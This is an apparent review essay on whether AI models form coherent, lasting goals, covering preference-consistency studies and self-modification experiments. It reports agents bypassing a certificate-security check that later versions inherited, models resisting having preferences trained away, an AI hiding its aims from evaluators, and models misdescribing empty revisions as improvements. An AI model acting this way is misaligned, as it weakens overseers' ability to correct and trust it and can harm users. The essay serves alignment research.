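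Numerical answers seem to be less consistent than choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models to see whether each one's numerical answers to different kinds of question could all come from a single utility function measured in dollars. All six failed, and some of their answers implied opposite rankings of the same two offers. This resembles the behaviour of the people who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. The test covered only three domains, though, and a model's judgements about preferences needn't reflect what it would pursue itself.

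### Does improving an option make it more attractive?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes reveals much about a model's values. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally prefer an improved version of A to B. They therefore took the same set of outcomes, which they count as 510, and expanded some of them into "ladders" of seven versions from worst to best. A ladder about the economy, for example, might run from a deep recession to a very mild one. They had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 write the new versions, revised some by hand, used GPT-5.5 to check the order, and kept 100 ladders.

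They then compared every rung of each ladder with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 sequences of seven win rates for each model. A sequence passes their monotonicity test if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next. For example, a sequence passes if the model picks the seven rungs over an alternative 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 times out of 20. It would fail if the fifth number were 9, because the model would have picked the fifth rung less often than the fourth, even though the fourth is worse.

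On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. The table shows the pass rates of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without letting them reason before answering. Nano and Mini are smaller versions of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
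| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped at every size of GPT-5.4 but made GLM-4.5 worse. The effect of size was less predictable. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with scale. They suggest that distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent.

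When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about which rung is better. The models didn't reliably apply that judgement when comparing the rungs with something else.

But the test is very strict, because one small dip fails a whole sequence. Most of the dips must have been small, since curves with no reversals accounted for about 93% of the variation in win rates. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have treated some neighbouring rungs as equivalent.

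In another way, the test is too easy. A sequence passes if the win rate never changes, so a model that picked the alternative every time would get a perfect score. Always picking it might be reasonable, since no improvement in the economy may be enough to outweigh a million deaths. But a model's pass rate then depends partly on how often the comparison is close for it. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and it also had the lowest share of sequences with a statistically significant trend (58.0% with reasoning). Reasoning also made significant trends less common at every size of GPT-5.4, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from flatter win rates.

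Some failures may also be preferential gaps. If Ruth had to choose between law and music, she might pick law before a small pay rise for lawyers and music after it, without going against any preference. A language model could fail a ladder in the same way. Ajayi and colleagues point out that the models usually answered decisively, but this is weak evidence against gaps because their setting made the models give their most likely answer nearly every time.

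With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed human disagreement about religion and freedom from their training data. This is plausible, but only one ladder was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

The ladders are good evidence that a well-fitting utility function can make a model's preferences look more orderly than they are. They are much weaker evidence on whether capability improves coherence, because six of the sixteen configurations were versions of GPT-5.4 and developers train models of different sizes differently.

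### Would a model work for what it prefers?

A model could rank outcomes consistently without caring whether any of them happened. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this by offering seven models, in return for good work, outcomes they had said they preferred.

They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas: countries, religions, animal species and political policies. In the first three, the outcomes were lives saved, such as those of 60 giant pandas. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, so these models were very coherent by the kind of test Mazeika and colleagues used.

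The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged the best. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. A panel of three other models compared the two versions without knowing which outcome each was for.

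If the preferences had motivated the models, the work done for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. The table shows this comparison and three others that Zhou and Ackerman ran to check that the tasks could detect a difference. Win rates exclude ties.

| Version of the instructions | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a preferred outcome | Offers a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
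| Urges the model to do its best | Leaves that out | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers a harmful outcome | Offers no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and the models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than with no prospect at all. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

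Simply asking the models for more effort improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. If saving the pandas had been one of their goals, they could have made the same effort without being asked. This counts against the objection that a well-trained assistant should work equally hard whatever the sponsor funds. The models may not have treated the offer as real. But the outcomes affected them to some extent, because their work was worse when the outcome was harmful, though Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

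This result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that models have preferences about which tasks to do. A model can prefer explaining a concept to giving relationship advice and still have no drive to bring about distant events. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. But valuing an outcome doesn't seem to lead models to work for it, and the case for convergence requires that it does. An agent that doesn't work for the outcomes it prefers has little reason to make its preferences consistent or to protect them from change.

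Zhou and Ackerman tested only seven models, none of them among the most capable, and only one kind of incentive. An agent that works on a project for weeks might behave differently from a model that writes one essay.

### Consistency across repeated runs

Hägele and colleagues look at how models fail, and leave aside what they say they want. Their measure, error incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three models each answer it four times:

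| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but only the first always makes the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues use similar calculations for multiple-choice questions and for programming tasks, where they count the tests that a model's code passes. They ran most questions at least 30 times. They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

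Hägele and colleagues found that error incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls this obvious, because models reason for longer on harder questions and make more random mistakes on them. However, Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, and found that runs with longer than usual reasoning were much more inconsistent in their errors than shorter ones, although about as accurate.

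That doesn't mean reasoning for longer makes a model less consistent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly in all but one. A model may instead reason for longer on runs where it has gone wrong. Averaging several attempts also reduced the variation, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

Error incoherence had no consistent relationship with model size. In the Qwen3 family, it fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably.

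The critic RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied that error incoherence rose with intelligence in two of their three main settings. But those two were the 2023 survey of people's impressions and the imitation task. The results for ordinary language models are mixed, as Hägele and colleagues also say in their revised summary.

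RobertM's main objection is that the measure has little to do with whether an AI pursues a goal. The nearly perfect model mentioned earlier, with an error incoherence of almost 100%, could be extremely good at achieving its goals. Error incoherence can also rise as a model becomes more accurate and more consistent. If training cuts a model's squared bias from 4 to 0.25 and its variance from 1 to 0.75, its error incoherence rises from 20% to 75%.

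The researchers reply that people would be much better off with the nearly perfect model than with one that had the same amount of error, all in the same direction. If the nearly perfect model did pursue a goal it hadn't been trained to pursue, that goal would probably differ from one run to the next. This is a fair point about models whose errors show up in testing. But RobertM also raises the case of an AI that hides its aims, which would look harmless while researchers were measuring it. Hägele and colleagues would count its eventual misbehaviour as bias, but they could only do so after it happened.

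The researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that they had overstated some of the implications for superintelligent AI. They have since revised the paper to use "error incoherence". *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that even if one accepts the definition, the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

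### What a test of lasting goals would need

Each of these studies tests for something that a model could have without having a lasting goal:

| Study | What it measures | What a model could do and still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether one utility function fits its stated choices | Ignore those preferences when it acts |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether its choices of task form cycles | Choose by habit, with no further aim |
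| Ajayi and colleagues | Whether improving an outcome ever makes it less attractive | Never respond to the improvement |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Whether it works harder for outcomes it prefers | Stop caring about them the next day |
| Hägele and colleagues | Whether it makes the same errors on every run | Make the same pointless mistake each time |

Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing whether preferences last. They asked models about seven outcomes at ten points in a growing log of software work, and the models' utilities hardly changed. But the log was unrelated to the outcomes, so it gave the models no reason to change their preferences.

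Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models disliked these futures more when the reversal involved a strong preference. This looks like goal preservation, but they say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Zhou and Ackerman's result is also a reason not to assume that a model would do anything about a future it says it dislikes.

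In a better test, researchers would follow an agent through long projects in which its choices had real effects. They would estimate its goals from its early choices and write down what they expected it to do later if it had those goals. They would then change the wording, the task and the people it worked with, and check whether their predictions held. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only where they know the right answer, and this test might avoid that limitation. A goal nobody specified has no right answer, but researchers could measure how far the agent later departed from the goal it had seemed to have at first.

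The agent would have to pursue the goal even when its instructions didn't mention it, or else the test would measure only obedience. Researchers would also need to distinguish final goals from means. For example, if an agent keeps acquiring computing time but stops once more of it no longer helps with its tasks, it probably wanted the computing time only as a means. Researchers could look for preferential gaps by offering slightly improved options, as in the small-improvement argument.

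Researchers would have to repeat these studies on newer models. The most capable models tested include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, but Ajayi and colleagues were already able to use GPT-5.5 as a judge. Comparing models of different sizes is also only a substitute for following one agent as it changes. To find out whether self-improvement makes goals more coherent, researchers would need to give an AI the same tests before and after it modifies itself.

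## What happens when present models modify themselves?

AI now does much of the work of developing new AI models, though people still direct it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

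Anthropic made these estimates from its own records, such as Slack messages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the company's research from outside for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes the finding hard to check.

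People still supervise the work and set its general direction. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But AI's research judgement is improving. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

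As long as people direct this work, it reveals little about what an AI would do with its own goals. Researchers have studied that question in much smaller experiments, most of which let a model change its instructions or code but not its weights.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It wrote a draft, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that no further change would help. If it adopted the draft, it left a message for the next version, which began the process again. Most runs had a limit of 20 revisions.

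Stroganov ran each model three times under each of three instructions, for 54 runs in total. The first instruction set no goal and let the model do whatever it liked with the tools. The second asked the model to make itself happier, and the third asked it to make itself better, with the model deciding what those words meant. All three said that stopping was acceptable. The table shows how many runs ended with the model choosing to stop.

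| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Share of drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4% |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, usually within three revisions. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let another of its runs continue to 101 revisions, and it didn't stop.

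Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. That is true of the Claude models and GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1 always stopped when it had no goal and never stopped when it was trying to be happier. Each combination of model and instruction was run only three times, so one different result would change a stopping rate by 33 percentage points. Grok-4's three attempts to become better ended only because they hit a technical limit after 18 or 19 revisions.

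The models that kept revising did so in different ways. At its 50th revision, GPT-4o kept the structure of its prompt, replaced words such as "Enhanced" with words such as "Unbounded", and described the result as a remarkable evolution. Grok-4 once added only the words "health literacy" and called this a genuine step forward.

When Gemini-3 Pro was trying to be happier, it turned itself into a series of characters. The Weaver became the Gardener because a tapestry doesn't grow. The Gardener became the Resonator because tending a garden felt like a responsibility. In one run, Gemini took on some version of the Gardener four times in 20 revisions. This is like Ruth under majority rule, who would always rather become someone other than the person she is considering. But it may not be a true cycle of preferences, because the prompts were different each time and Gemini mostly compared each character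 with the one just before it.

### Did the revisions change anything?

Stroganov tested a sample of the revisions models had made to improve themselves. Each model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the revised one. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same with the answers in reverse order.

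| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first revision, when the old prompt was empty. Comparisons involving their later revisions split evenly between better, worse and no difference. GPT-5.1 made itself worse more often than better, as its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400 and its answers became wordier. In the 631 notes the models wrote about these decisions, they never considered that a difference between two answers might be due to chance.

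The case for convergence depends on a capable agent noticing when it is wasting resources. GPT-4o made about a hundred revisions that probably changed nothing, and called them improvements. It dates from 2024, but GPT-5.1, which came out at about the same time as the two Claude models, also failed to notice that it was getting worse. So being newer doesn't seem to guarantee that a model will notice waste.

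### What stayed the same

The values in the models' prompts changed less than the wording. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in a majority of every model's runs, usually from the first revision. (GPT-4o mostly wrote about accuracy and transparency instead of honesty.) GPT-4o still expressed these values after 101 revisions, although about 30% of the distinct words in its prompt were typically new in each revision. When models had no assigned goal, none wrote a prompt about deceiving people or seeking power.

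Other values did not always last. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Claude Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight, with no mention of helping anyone: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

This is weak evidence that goals survive self-modification, mainly because the models' weights never changed. The same trained model wrote every version, so it could have put in the same values each time without trying to protect them. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without letting them modify themselves. The values in each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, which suggests that the values came from training.

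GPT-4o's long run is also less impressive than it sounds because, if its revisions didn't change its answers, its values had little chance to change either. Even if all 101 revisions had been real tests, one run without a loss would be compatible with a risk of loss of almost 3% per revision, and a goal with that risk would almost certainly not survive 1,000 revisions.

The experiment also measured what models wrote about their values, not how they acted on them. Stroganov classified the meaning of each prompt only at the start and end of a run, and tracked keywords in between. The companies that provide the models may also add hidden instructions, which could explain some of the differences between models.

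### Systems that keep what tests well

Some systems rewrite their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, edits its code, tests the new version on programming tasks, and keeps promising versions in an archive to build on. The language model it uses stays the same. In Hyperagents, a 2026 system, one agent does the tasks, and another can rewrite both that agent and its own procedure for making improvements.

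A change can last in a self-modifying system even if nobody wanted it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some of Hyperagents' test tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had signed. The improving agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on clean tasks. The instruction could have survived because nothing in the clean tests selected against it, even if the agent wasn't protecting it.

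The Decoder reports that Anthropic has warned of a similar problem on a larger scale, in which full recursive self-improvement could make rare cases of misalignment more frequent and harder to understand.

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let a system change its weights as well as its code. They started with the language model Qwen3.8-27B and a simple program that let it use tools. Each new version took over the next round of research, for up to ten three-hour rounds. A separate controller, which the system couldn't edit, accepted any new version that ran properly, whether or not it was better.

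The table shows results from four runs with different goals. The tests cover graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition maths (AIME 2026), computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

| Goal | Science | Maths | Computer tasks | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Improve in any way | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
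| Improve reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Improve tool use | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Improve knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

The knowledge run is the clearest case of recursive improvement. The system first changed its code, which raised its score on factual questions from 82% to 85%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them, which raised the score to 88%. But by the end of the run, its science score had fallen 12 points, and it solved 5 of the 89 computer tasks, down from 11.

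In all four runs, the system's score fell on at least one test, even though it had been told to preserve its other abilities. Some of these changes may be noise, since the maths test has only 30 problems and there was only one run for each goal. The fall in science is harder to explain as noise. In another run, Qu and colleagues told the system to raise its score on SimpleQA itself and let it ask what that score was. It finished at 65.6%, more than 16 points below where it had started.

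These tests measure skills, not values. An update that makes a model worse at science might also make it less honest, but none of the four tests was designed to detect that.

### Measuring drift

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) try to catch unwanted changes as they happen. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, repeatedly improve its work on 189 tasks in programming, maths and truthfulness. Their "Goal Drift Index" combines changes in the output's meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). Work on a task stops if the index passes 0.44, or if the model is too likely to lose its earlier gains, satisfies none of its constraints or has stopped improving.

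| Domain | Gain in quality | Average drift | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 18.3% | 0.32 | 0 |
| Maths | 16.8% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 3.8% | 0.35 | 170 |

More than half of the constraint violations were fabrications. Early improvements came with little drift, but by the second or third cycle the model was gaining about a third less per unit of drift. Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven cycles. This would limit drift but give up any later gains, which they expect to be small.

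Despite its name, the index measures changes in text. A model may change its answer a lot to fix a serious error while keeping the same goal, or write exactly as before after acquiring a new goal that it has no reason to act on yet. The results are also hard to interpret because Sahoo and colleagues say in one place that 27.5% of tasks settled within the limit and in another that 91.5% did.

Changes in behaviour are better evidence of a change in values. The customer-service agent, for example, learned from its past cases to offer refunds nobody had asked for. Pu and colleagues cite studies in which harmless-looking training, or just accumulated experience, weakened models' safety. They also cite work showing that agents which adapt as they explore can become biased in how they allocate things. In these cases, the values or priorities people wanted could erode as a side effect of learning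 something else.

There is also evidence of the opposite tendency, since some models have acted to keep their existing preferences from being trained away.

### Is there any sign of one lasting goal?

The Claude models tended to stop revising, and said this was because they had found no evidence that another revision would help. Their stopping could look like convergence, but an agent preserving its goal would reject a revision because the next version would want something else.

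The models didn't settle on the same prompt each time, either. Claude Sonnet's three final prompts for happiness ranged from 8 to 203 words. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of value words and 0 means no overlap, final prompts from different runs of the same model scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.48 for prompts from different models. This suggests that each model tends weakly toward its own set of values.

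The evidence against convergence is weak too. GPT-4o may have kept rewriting its prompt because it couldn't detect that nothing was changing, and RSI-Env's losses may just be the result of bad training. A more capable system might avoid both problems. These experiments are evidence against the idea that letting a present model edit itself is enough to make it more coherent, but we can infer much less from them about an AI that can reliably measure what its edits do.

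None of these experiments tested whether an agent's preferences became more consistent as it modified itself. Researchers could test this by adapting RSI-Env, where each version can already change its weights and run the next round. They would start with an agent whose preferences contain a known cycle that wastes something it needs, such as computing time. After each round, an evaluator outside the agent's control would test what the agent chose and what it would work for.

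The experiment would need many copies of the same starting agent, because copies might repair the cycle in different ways and end up with different goals. It would also need a comparison group updated by a fixed outside model, as in some of Qu and colleagues' runs. If the cycle disappeared equally often in both groups, the likely cause would be retraining in general, not the agent's own interest in becoming coherent. If it disappeared mainly when agents updated themselves, researchers could offer those agents a different ranking and see whether they refused it.
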